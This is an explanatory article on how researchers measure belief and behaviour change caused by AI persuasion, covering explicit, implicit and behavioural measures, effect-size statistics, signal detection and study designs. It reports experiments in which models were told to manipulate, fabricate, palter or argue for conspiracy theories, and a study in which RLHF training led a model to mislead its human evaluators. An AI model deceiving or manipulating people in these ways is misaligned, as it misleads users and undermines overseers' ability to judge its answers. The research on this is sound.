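# Self-report, implicit and behavioural measures of belief change caused by AI

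## What self-reports, implicit tests and behaviour each record

Research on AI persuasion examines how talking to an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, changes what people think and do. Most studies are experiments in which volunteers talk to a model instructed to argue for something, and researchers then compare them with people who had no such conversation. Researchers can use three kinds of measure for this comparison. An explicit measure, or self-report, is a direct question about what a person believes, likes or intends, answered on a scale. An implicit measure, which many psychologists call indirect, is a task from which researchers infer an association or evaluation using the person's speed or errors, without asking about it. A behavioural measure is a record of something the person does, such as signing, donating, buying or sharing.

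Suppose a man who sleeps badly asks a chatbot about a herbal sleeping tablet, and the chatbot praises it. Afterwards he rates the tablet's safety at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. He then does a timed sorting task. In one round he presses the same key for the tablet's name and words like "harmless", and in another for the tablet's name and words like "poison". He is quicker when the tablet is paired with words like "poison". Finally, an order page offers him a month's supply for £15, and he closes the page.

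These three results are consistent with each other, so none has to be dismissed as error. The rating is his answer when asked whether the tablet is safe, and it may be sincere or merely polite. The sorting speeds suggest that he readily associates the tablet's name with danger, perhaps because he has spent years reading warnings about sleeping pills that he thinks do not apply to this one. Closing the page shows that he did not want the tablet at £15 that evening. He may think it is safe but too expensive, or safe but useless. A more desperate person could rate the same tablet at 30 and order it anyway.

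*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a study close to this case, but without a timed task. Participants in Britain, the United States and India read about two invented supplements, one stronger but with worse side effects, and marked which they preferred on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to promote one of the two. After marking their preference again, they could give up some or all of a cash bonus for a trial of the supplement they had chosen. A fifth of the bonus bought a three-day supply, and the whole bonus bought a seven-day supply. Participants did not know that the supplements were invented, so the choice felt real.

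### Belief, attitude, association, intention and action

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the tablet does no harm. Because beliefs can be false, they are central to any question about misleading people. An attitude is how favourably a person evaluates something. Two people can agree on every fact about the tablet, including how many users wake up groggy, and still differ over whether they like it.

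Studies often describe changes in preferences or choices as changes in belief. Akbulut and colleagues report "belief change", but for supplements they recorded a preference, and for finance they recorded how people would divide a hypothetical sum between two investment funds. Both are reasonable things to measure, but neither shows that anyone came to believe something false.

An association is a link between two ideas that makes one tend to bring the other to mind. It is not a belief that the ideas are related in a particular way. Even reading "the tablet is not safe" puts the tablet next to safety, so a person can associate the two while rejecting the claim that the tablet is safe. The psychologist Patricia Devine made a version of this point about race in 1989, as Payne and Gawronski (2010) recount in *A History of Implicit Social Cognition*. She argued that nearly everyone who grows up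 in a culture learns its stereotypes, so the stereotypes come to mind automatically even for people who think them wrong. In her view, prejudiced people differ from unprejudiced people in endorsing the stereotypes. Russell Fazio, another psychologist, disagreed, arguing that automatic reactions differ from person to person because people's own attitudes differ. The dispute is relevant to chatbots because a chatbot could strengthen an association just by mentioning two things together many times.

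An intention is a plan to act, which a person may not carry out. The man might say he means to order the tablet next week but never order it.

Self-reports can measure beliefs, attitudes and intentions if the question is worded for the one the researcher wants and the person is able and willing to answer it. Implicit tests measure associations, including the quick good-or-bad reactions that many psychologists count as a kind of attitude. Behavioural measures record actions. Inferring anything else from an action is often unreliable, because price, habit and convenience also affect what people do.

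### Why psychologists began to distrust the answers

For most of the twentieth century, social psychologists measured attitudes by asking people about them. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, reviewed the 1989 issues of four journals and found 47 studies that measured attitudes. All 47 used direct measures, and six also used indirect ones.

One reason to doubt self-reports was that people may be unwilling to say what they feel. In 1971 Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the "bogus pipeline", in which researchers wire participants to a machine and tell them, falsely, that it can detect their true feelings. Under this procedure people admitted to more racial prejudice than they ordinarily did. But the method is cumbersome and depends on deceiving all participants. Payne and Gawronski describe how, by 1995, Fazio and others had offered priming as a replacement.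 In a typical priming task the participant sees a face and then sorts a word as good or bad as fast as possible. If faces of one group speed up the sorting of bad words, the researcher infers a negative reaction to that group without asking about it.

The other reason, which came from research on memory, was that people may be unable to say what they think. Patients with amnesia who are shown a list of words later do no better than chance at picking out which words they saw. But when they guess how to complete word fragments, they do better with words from the list. They have kept some memory of the list that a direct question does not reveal.

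Greenwald and Banaji argued that attitudes can work in the same way. Part of their evidence is a 1977 experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed people a teacher coached to behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version thought worse of his looks, mannerisms and accent, though his accent was the same in both versions. They believed that these traits had made them dislike him, but their dislike had made them rate the traits lower. Their answers were therefore wrong even if they were honest.

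Greenwald and Banaji also complained that nobody had a good indirect measure of differences between individuals. Three years later, Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that compares how fast people pair two categories with two attributes. The sleeper's task is similar but cruder. A proper IAT would also need a second product, because the result is always a comparison. It can show that someone associates one tablet with safety more readily than another, but not how safe either tablet seems on its own. Greenwald and colleagues were fairly cautious about the test's resistance to faking, writing only that it *may* reveal attitudes that people would rather not express.

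The word "implicit" causes confusion because some psychologists use it for a kind of test and others for a kind of mental state. Payne and Gawronski warn against assuming that people are unaware of what a test measures just because the test does not rely on introspection, and they think the evidence clearly contradicts that assumption. It is safer to use the word only for the test and to treat awareness as a separate question.

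The two reasons for doubt also call for different remedies. Greenwald and Banaji note that indirect measures are useful but not essential when the only problem is guarded answers. They become essential when introspection itself fails. Few people are ashamed to call a sleeping tablet safe, so embarrassment is a weak reason for adding a timed task to a supplement study. (Participants might still guess what the researcher hopes to find and oblige, which is a demand effect, and that is a better reason.)

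### The statistics

People who talk to a supplement chatbot may think better of supplements than other people do because the chatbot persuaded them, or because people who already like supplements seek out such chatbots. Random assignment rules out the second explanation. A computer randomly assigns people to talk to the AI or to join a control group, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. The average difference between them afterwards is the treatment effect.

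The measured effect depends a good deal on what the control group does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had theirs talk with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling, so their treatment effects compare persuasion with ordinary chat. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs six cards that also favoured one supplement. Of the 505 people in that control group whose starting preference went against the cards, 234 switched sides. The study therefore measures what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material. The effect could well be larger if the comparison were with no information at all.

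Those counts also help explain percentage points and odds ratios. When the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, 271 of 492 people (55.1 per cent) switched to the supplement it promoted, against 46.3 per cent of the control group. The difference is 8.7 percentage points, or about nine extra people in every hundred. An odds ratio instead compares the odds of switching, which were 271 to 221 (1.23) with the chatbot and 234 to 271 (0.86) in the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.42. People who used the chatbot were about 19 per cent more likely to switch, not 42 per cent, since 55.1 is 1.19 times 46.3.

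Odds ratios also don't show how common the outcome is. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, but a rate of 2 per cent to only about 4 per cent.

In the same study, 117 of the 1,059 participants given the manipulative chatbot (11.0 per cent) took the paid trial, compared with 102 of the 1,051 given the cards (9.7 per cent). The odds ratio is 1.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.87 to 1.53. That range includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 1.42, the odds ratio for preferences. The data therefore don't show whether the chatbot changed preferences without changing behaviour.

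Six points on a 100-point scale are not comparable with six points on a seven-point scale, so researchers compare ratings using the standardised effect size, d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the chatbot group rates the tablet's safety at 62 on average, the control group rates it at 56 and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 6/20, or 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group then scores higher than about 62 per cent of the control group. Among people who mostly agree with each other, with a standard deviation of 10, the same six points would give a d of 0.6. A large d can therefore reflect a uniform sample as well as a persuasive chatbot.

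Standardising lets researchers pool studies that used different scales. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined twelve comparisons of AI and human persuaders. Some used five-point scales, some used 101-point scales and one used a yes-or-no answer. Using Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples, they found a negligible average difference of 0.02.

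A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared fifteen combinations of model and prompt, and asked whether those that most increased support for a petition also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05, but with only fifteen points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 by a standard calculation. Because this correlation is between conditions, it does not show whether individuals who like a petition are more likely to sign it.

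Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. One way to estimate it is test-retest reliability, the correlation between two sittings of the same test. If the man rates the tablet at 80 on Monday and 45 on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, and other people's ratings shift as much, the rating has low reliability. This noise weakens the rating's correlation with any other measure. If safety ratings and the amount people spend truly correlate at 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, a researcher can expect to see a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32. Noise affects comparisons between group averages less, because random errors tend to cancel out. A test can therefore be reliable enough to detect that a chatbot changed the average belief of a thousand people, but too noisy to determine whether it changed one particular person's belief.

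Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts another outcome, usually behaviour. If people who rate the tablet as safe buy it far more often than people who do not, the rating has predictive validity for buying. Greenwald and Banaji recall that psychologists worried for decades about weak correlations between self-reported attitudes and behaviour, until later work showed that attitudes predict behaviour well when people have them in mind and see their relevance. Even good predictive validity does not guarantee that a treatment which shifts the score will shift the behaviour. A safety rating could predict buying very well because health enthusiasts both trust tablets and buy them, and a chatbot could still raise everyone's rating by ten points without increasing sales.

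### What studies of AI have mostly measured

Hölbling and colleagues pooled twelve comparisons, ten of which used an outcome they class as an attitude. Two of those ten measured how effective a message seemed, which is not the same as whether it changed people's minds about its subject. Of the other two comparisons, one measured an intention and one a behaviour. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues still described the field as overwhelmingly concerned with attitudes.

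The usual worry about persuasive AI is that it will lead people to believe false things or to act in ways they otherwise would not. An attitude score is weak evidence of either. If the chatbot truthfully tells the sleeper that few users wake up groggy, he should like the tablet more, but his liking would rise in the same way if the chatbot had made that up.

Attitude scores can also miss people whom an AI moves to act. In the second of two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a persuasive conversation raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, while support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Most of the change in attitude came from people who had not supported the cause beforehand, while most of the extra signatures came from people who had. A record of behaviour would not be enough by itself either, because the man who closed the order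 page without buying anything may still tell his sister that the tablet is harmless.

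## Deciding what would count as having been misled

A chatbot can raise the sleepless man's liking for the tablet by the same amount whether it tells him the truth, lies to him, or offers no evidence and keeps telling him that his tiredness is hurting his children.

A falsehood can also change people's attitudes when they recognise it as false. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study of deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did. The videos lowered support for the politicians they targeted, even when viewers suspected the footage was fake.

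A researcher who wants to say that an AI misled someone therefore needs a standard to hold the person's new view against. The serious candidates are the truth, where somebody knows it, the view people reach after balanced deliberation, and the choice the person would make if fully informed. The truth is the best standard when it is available. The other two are for questions of policy or personal preference, which have no answer key, and both are shakier. (The law has its own definitions of deception, which matter mainly for audits.)

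### Questions with known answers

In the simplest design, participants judge claims that the researchers have already checked. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,780 ratings of true and false news headlines by 589 Americans. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a verdict of true or false. Others also saw a reason, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The feedback was honest for some headlines and deceptive for others.

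A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. This influence was clearly bad, because the researchers knew which headlines were true and people's beliefs became less accurate.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade better than honest ones, but that claim is weaker. They compared how far ratings moved in either direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation but can lower it by three after a deceptive one, which may account for some of the difference.

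In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to spot a bad adviser over several conversations. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model instructed to defend a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 21 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, they could not tell good advice from bad by the arguments alone. The model persuaded them 38 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 48 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong.

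These questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, 90 students got 47 per cent of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little reason to defend their first answers. The known-truth standard generally has this weakness, because people often have no stake in questions with clear answers. Results from such questions may not carry over to beliefs about health or politics.

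Conspiracy theories are closer to beliefs that matter to people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance.

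An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so a rise in belief nearly always made a person's view less accurate. But a person whose belief rises from 20 to 30 still thinks the theory is probably wrong, so a rise does not always produce a false belief. A study of this kind should report how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale as well as the average change.

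### Why counting false statements is not enough

Deciding whether an AI misled someone requires examining the person as well as the AI's statements. Even if a chatbot says many false things and people then agree with it, it may not have misled them.

The third experiment by Costello and colleagues shows one problem with this. They told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and belief still rose on average, but by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. The rise was smaller partly because in some conversations the model failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations from the first two experiments, where nobody had asked for accuracy, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points respectively.

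Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. For example, a chatbot could truthfully tell the sleepless man that no customer has ever sued the tablet's maker, when the tablet only went on sale last week. The statement would pass a fact-check but still leave him with a false impression.

In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, the share of false claims was a poor guide to the harm. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, with 41 per cent of its claims false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it by only 16.1 points, though 89 per cent of its claims were false. Three or four models are too few to establish a trend.

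The opposite problem is that false statements may not be what persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims using an AI fact-checker that agreed well with professionals. Their most successful method of training models to be more persuasive used a version of GPT-4o trained to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to move their opinion most.

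The table gives the effects in percentage points. Persuasion here means the change in agreement with a political statement.

| What the researchers varied | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.26, could be chance | +4.89 |
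| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.73, could be chance | −2.51 |

Most methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade did, but it lowered the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent. Training on past persuasive conversations made models more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

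The lies also didn't seem to be what made the models persuasive, since asking a model to fabricate produced more false claims but no extra persuasion. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, offers a likely explanation: models persuade by making many claims, and they run out of reliable ones as they make more.

Under the most persuasive combination of settings, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. But the experiment measured agreement with a policy, so it cannot show how many of those false claims anyone believed. A participant might have been persuaded by the fifteen or so accurate ones. To find out, researchers would have to ask people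 afterwards about the specific claims.

### Discernment and readiness to believe

A test of whether AI has misled someone needs true claims as well as false ones. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person may reject false headlines only because they reject all headlines. Likewise, someone who believes more falsehoods after talking to a chatbot may have become more willing to believe claims in general.

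Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that a person finds each claim more or less plausible, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that the person believes any claim above some threshold. Believing a true claim is a hit, and believing a false one is a false alarm. Discernment, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of true and false claims. The threshold, written c, is zero when the person leans neither way and negative when they lean towards believing.

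Both come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose that before talking to a chatbot, people believe 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. Then z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 1.10 and c is −0.29. Afterwards they believe 90 per cent of the true claims and 60 per cent of the false ones.

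| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims believed | 80% | 90% |
| False claims believed | 40% | 60% |
| Difference | 40 points | 30 points |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.77 |

A study that used only false claims would report a 20-point rise in false belief. That figure would be correct, but it would suggest that people had become much worse at telling true from false, when d′ has hardly changed and they have lowered their threshold for judging a claim true.

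Guay and colleagues measure discernment more simply, as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. On that measure, these people have lost a quarter of their discernment, because the difference falls from 40 points to 30. The two measures give different results because belief in true claims was already high and could rise less than belief in false ones. If d′ had stayed at exactly 1.10 while belief in true claims rose to 90 per cent, belief in false claims would have risen to about 57 per cent and the difference would still have shrunk to 33 points. So roughly seven of the ten lost points come from the lower threshold. In this example d′ is the better measure, provided that plausibility follows two bell curves of equal width, which is an assumption. The safest course is to publish both belief rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

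Whether the change harmed these people depends on how many of the claims they read next are true. If 95 of the next 100 are true, they will believe one more falsehood than before and nine or ten more truths. If only half are true, they will believe ten more falsehoods and five more truths. The two increases are equal when two-thirds of the claims are true. Guay and colleagues note that true news is far more common than false news on social media, but a person talking to a chatbot instructed to deceive may meet a much higher share of false claims. Guay and colleagues recommend that researchers decide and state how they will weight the two kinds of error before they collect data.

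Other influences reduce discernment without changing the threshold. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurrying people lowered their estimated discernment from 1.44 to 1.17 without making them more likely to call headlines true. The threshold can also vary from claim to claim. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists "myside bias", a tendency to accept claims that suit one's own side, as a separate cause of false belief. In a study of political chatbots, if most of the false items favour one party, a chatbot that only makes people like that party more will appear to have reduced their discernment.

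*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that people became worse at judging a model's answers after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, even though nobody had told it to deceive. In this method, developers train a model to give answers that people approve of. Thirty-five readers judged answers that a small model, now long out of date, gave to questions about long passages before and after this training. They had three minutes per answer and earned more for judging correctly.

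In one version of the experiment, approval rose by 6 percentage points although the model's accuracy barely improved, and readers' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of its answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. If accuracy stayed flat, the overall figures imply that wrongly approved answers rose by about 11 percentage points as a share of all answers, while rightly approved answers fell by about 5. Readers had therefore become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since greater generosity alone would have raised approval of right answers too. They had only three minutes to check a passage of several thousand words, so the result is about hurried readers, but many people who use chatbots are also in a hurry.

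### Memories of things that never happened

Researchers can also be sure of the truth if they invent an event and ask whether people remember it. *Synthetic Human Memories (2024)* defines false memories as recollections of events that never occurred, or recollections that differ significantly from what happened.

Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, asked an undergraduate with no special training to make deepfakes of invented scandals about two Irish politicians. They showed 443 people one fake story along with true ones and asked after each whether they remembered the event. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6 per cent claimed to remember the scandal when they had only read about it, 14 per cent when the story included a deepfake made with free tools, and 25 per cent when the deepfake was made with a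 paid service.

The text group matters because some people will say they remember almost anything. In *Face/Off*, an experiment with invented film remakes, 40 per cent of people who saw a deepfake clip of a remake of *The Shining* said they remembered the remake, as did 39 per cent of those who only read about it. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes and criticised many for having no such comparison.

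Including true stories matters for the same reason. When Murphy and colleagues asked which stories were fake, 76 to 78 per cent of participants correctly identified the invented scandal. But 33 per cent also said that a true story was fake, so some of the apparent skill at spotting fakes was general suspicion.

### What people would think after deliberating

Researchers cannot look up the right rate of income tax to check whether an AI has misled someone about it. For questions like this, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll. The poll's organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. This comparison is appealing because people who disagree about taxes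 may still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change one's mind.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls and had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

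The two tended to move together for proposals about American politics (p = 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in fifty) and about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). There was no sign of a link among people who had discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable.

That conclusion seems too generous. The benchmark compares people's average final views, and a chatbot can produce the same average by worse means. A chatbot that invented a statistic in favour of a proposal would score well if the citizens in the poll had also become more favourable to it, while one that told people an important fact missing from the briefing materials could score badly. Hewitt and colleagues accept much of this. They say that similar results do not imply similar mechanisms, that a model might sometimes do better than a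 poll, and that developers should not use the benchmark as a training target.

The overall averages also don't show a difference in how far apart the parties were afterwards. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the chatbot conversations it was essentially unchanged. The researchers suggest that chatbots may be more likely than fellow citizens to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

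The method also requires a recent poll on the same question. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. The benchmark is useful as a warning. If a model pushes people firmly away from the views reached through deliberation, someone should read the conversations to find out why.

### What the person would choose if fully informed

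Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a personal decision, such as whether to take a sleeping tablet. The test is whether he would still choose the tablet if he knew the relevant facts, regardless of what other people would conclude after deliberating. Researchers can approximate this by correcting everything false or misleading that the chatbot said and asking him again. If he no longer wants the tablet, his preference probably depended on those claims.

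Costello and colleagues did something close to this for beliefs. When the AI had argued participants into believing a conspiracy theory, the researchers told them that it had misled them. A second AI conversation then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak. One participant in the second experiment began 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99 after the first conversation and dropped to 10 after the correction.

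That last number is a reason to be cautious about the method. Participants in the first experiment also ended, on average, 5.8 points below where they had started. If the correction had only removed the effect of the false claims, belief should have returned to roughly its old level. But the correcting AI also argued against the theory, and people who have just learned that researchers tricked them may overreact or give the answer that now seems expected. So the 19.2 points don't measure how much the first conversation deceived them.

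A better design would give the same correction to a control group that never heard the false claims. Whatever part of the gap between the groups closes after the correction depended on missing or false information. The fourth experiment came closer to this design by also correcting the conversations in which the AI had argued against conspiracy theories. Those changes in belief persisted, as would be expected if they were based mainly on accurate claims.

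Any gap that remains is still hard to interpret. The man may now have good reasons to want the tablet, or the lie may have left a good impression that the correction did not erase. Petrova reports that fact-checks did not fully undo the damage deepfakes did to politicians' reputations. Asking whether people still believe the false claim would help, because someone who rejects it but keeps the attitude is no longer mistaken about that fact, even though a lie shaped how they feel.

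Researchers also have to decide which facts count as full information. For the tablet, the list should surely include side effects and price, and perhaps that the chatbot's owner earns a commission on every sale. If researchers write the list after seeing the results, they can make almost any influence look like deception. Choosing the facts is harder in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, because both supplements were invented and a fully informed participant would know there was nothing to buy. A study with invented products needs an invented fact sheet, with enough detail about benefits and side effects for participants to work out which product suits them.

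## Asking people what they believe

After deciding what counts as being misled, most researchers look for it by asking people the same question before and after they talk to an AI. This method is cheap and can detect small changes, but people can change their answers without changing their beliefs.

### The before-and-after design

Participants read a statement, such as "The government should charge drivers for every mile they drive", and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, where an AI argues for the statement, or a control group, where an AI chats about something unrelated, such as pets. Afterwards, both groups rate the statement again.

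Suppose the treatment group's average rises 12 points, from 40 to 52, and the control group's rises 3 points, from 40 to 43, although nobody in it discussed road charges. Some people in the control group may have clicked carelessly the first time, or thought the question over while they chatted about pets. People in the treatment group could have done the same, so the best estimate of the arguments' effect is 12 − 3, or 9 points.

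The first rating is useful because people's starting views differ widely. If one group happens to contain more people who hate road charges, its second ratings will probably be lower even if the AI has no effect. Measuring how far each person moved removes most of this chance difference, so a study of the same size can detect a smaller effect. Researchers usually do this with a statistical model that predicts the second rating from the first rating and the group. When the groups have similar average first ratings, the model gives nearly the same answer as subtracting each person's first rating from their second.

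Asking people to rate their belief beforehand could affect their second answer, by alerting them to the purpose of the study or by making them repeat their first number to seem consistent. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* recounts that researchers have long worried about both effects, but Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in 2021 that a first rating made estimates more precise without biasing them.

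*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check. GPT-4 argued against people's own positions on immigration (1,862 Americans) or on politics in the classroom (1,819). Attitudes generally moved 2.5 to 4 points further towards the AI's position than in the control groups. Effects were about the same size on a question asked only at the end, about voting for a candidate who shared the AI's position. The check is partial because everyone had rated the policy itself before the AI made its case.

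An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved 9 points or that one person in ten moved 90, so it isn't the percentage of people who changed sides.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether AI can change attitudes more than skilled people can. Three of its four experiments measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The first three involved 16,088 conversations and 4,055 people recruited through a website that pays volunteers to take part in research.

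Each participant answered three questions about one of ten British policy proposals on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. The participant then exchanged messages with a persuader for two to ten turns, typically about 14 minutes, and answered the same questions again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. People in the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

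| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to about 13 points, the AI's own effect. The humans were skilled and had incentives to do well. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 people who started the tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1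 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Debaters might therefore do better if they could talk instead of type, though the experiments did not test that.

The averages also hide differences between participants. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 among people who already leaned towards it. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. The difference makes comparisons between studies risky, since a chatbot will look more persuasive if the researchers choose unpopular policies. Of the people who opposed a policy at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared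 with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

About 5 per cent of participants left before giving a second rating. In the first two experiments, more participants left conversations with humans than with the AI, which could distort the comparison if those who left were unusually easy to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the AI's lead under the worst assumptions about who had left, and it remained above zero.

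### Telling researchers what they want to hear

People who have just spent 14 minutes with a partner who argued for road charges can guess which way the researchers expect their ratings to move, and some may change their ratings to match. People in the control group, who have been chatting about pets, get no such hint, so a neutral control chat does not remove demand effects. In the earlier example, if 4 of the treatment group's 12 points came from politeness, the arguments added only 5 points, but the study would still report 9.

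The best evidence that demand effects matter little comes from *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018). Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the results. Offering people money to confirm the hypothesis sometimes did, but the average effect was still too small to detect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports a similar result among 2,254 people. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

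These results are only partly reassuring about chatbot studies. Mummolo and Peterson expect small demand effects partly because participants usually see one version of a survey and struggle to work out what the researchers are comparing. That reason hardly applies when participants answer the same question twice, with a one-sided argument in between. But even participants who knew the hypothesis did not generally help to confirm it.

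However, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately told participants what to expect or gave them similar cues, and found that people moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the expected answer on average. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 28, that would be about 6 points, which is less than half of the AI's effect in the contest with experts but more than the whole effect that Argyle and colleagues found. The average is a poor guide to any particular study, because the effect in a new study is likely to fall between −0.46, with people moving away from the expected answer, and 0.89.

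This problem affects the AI's lead over humans less than it affects the AI's 13-point effect. Both kinds of partner argued for the same side, and participants did not know which kind they had. Any wish to please should therefore have raised both sets of ratings by a similar amount, leaving the difference between them mostly unchanged. Some of the AI's lead may still come from a wish to please, because the AI made far more factual claims than the humans did, which may have made the expected answer more obvious.

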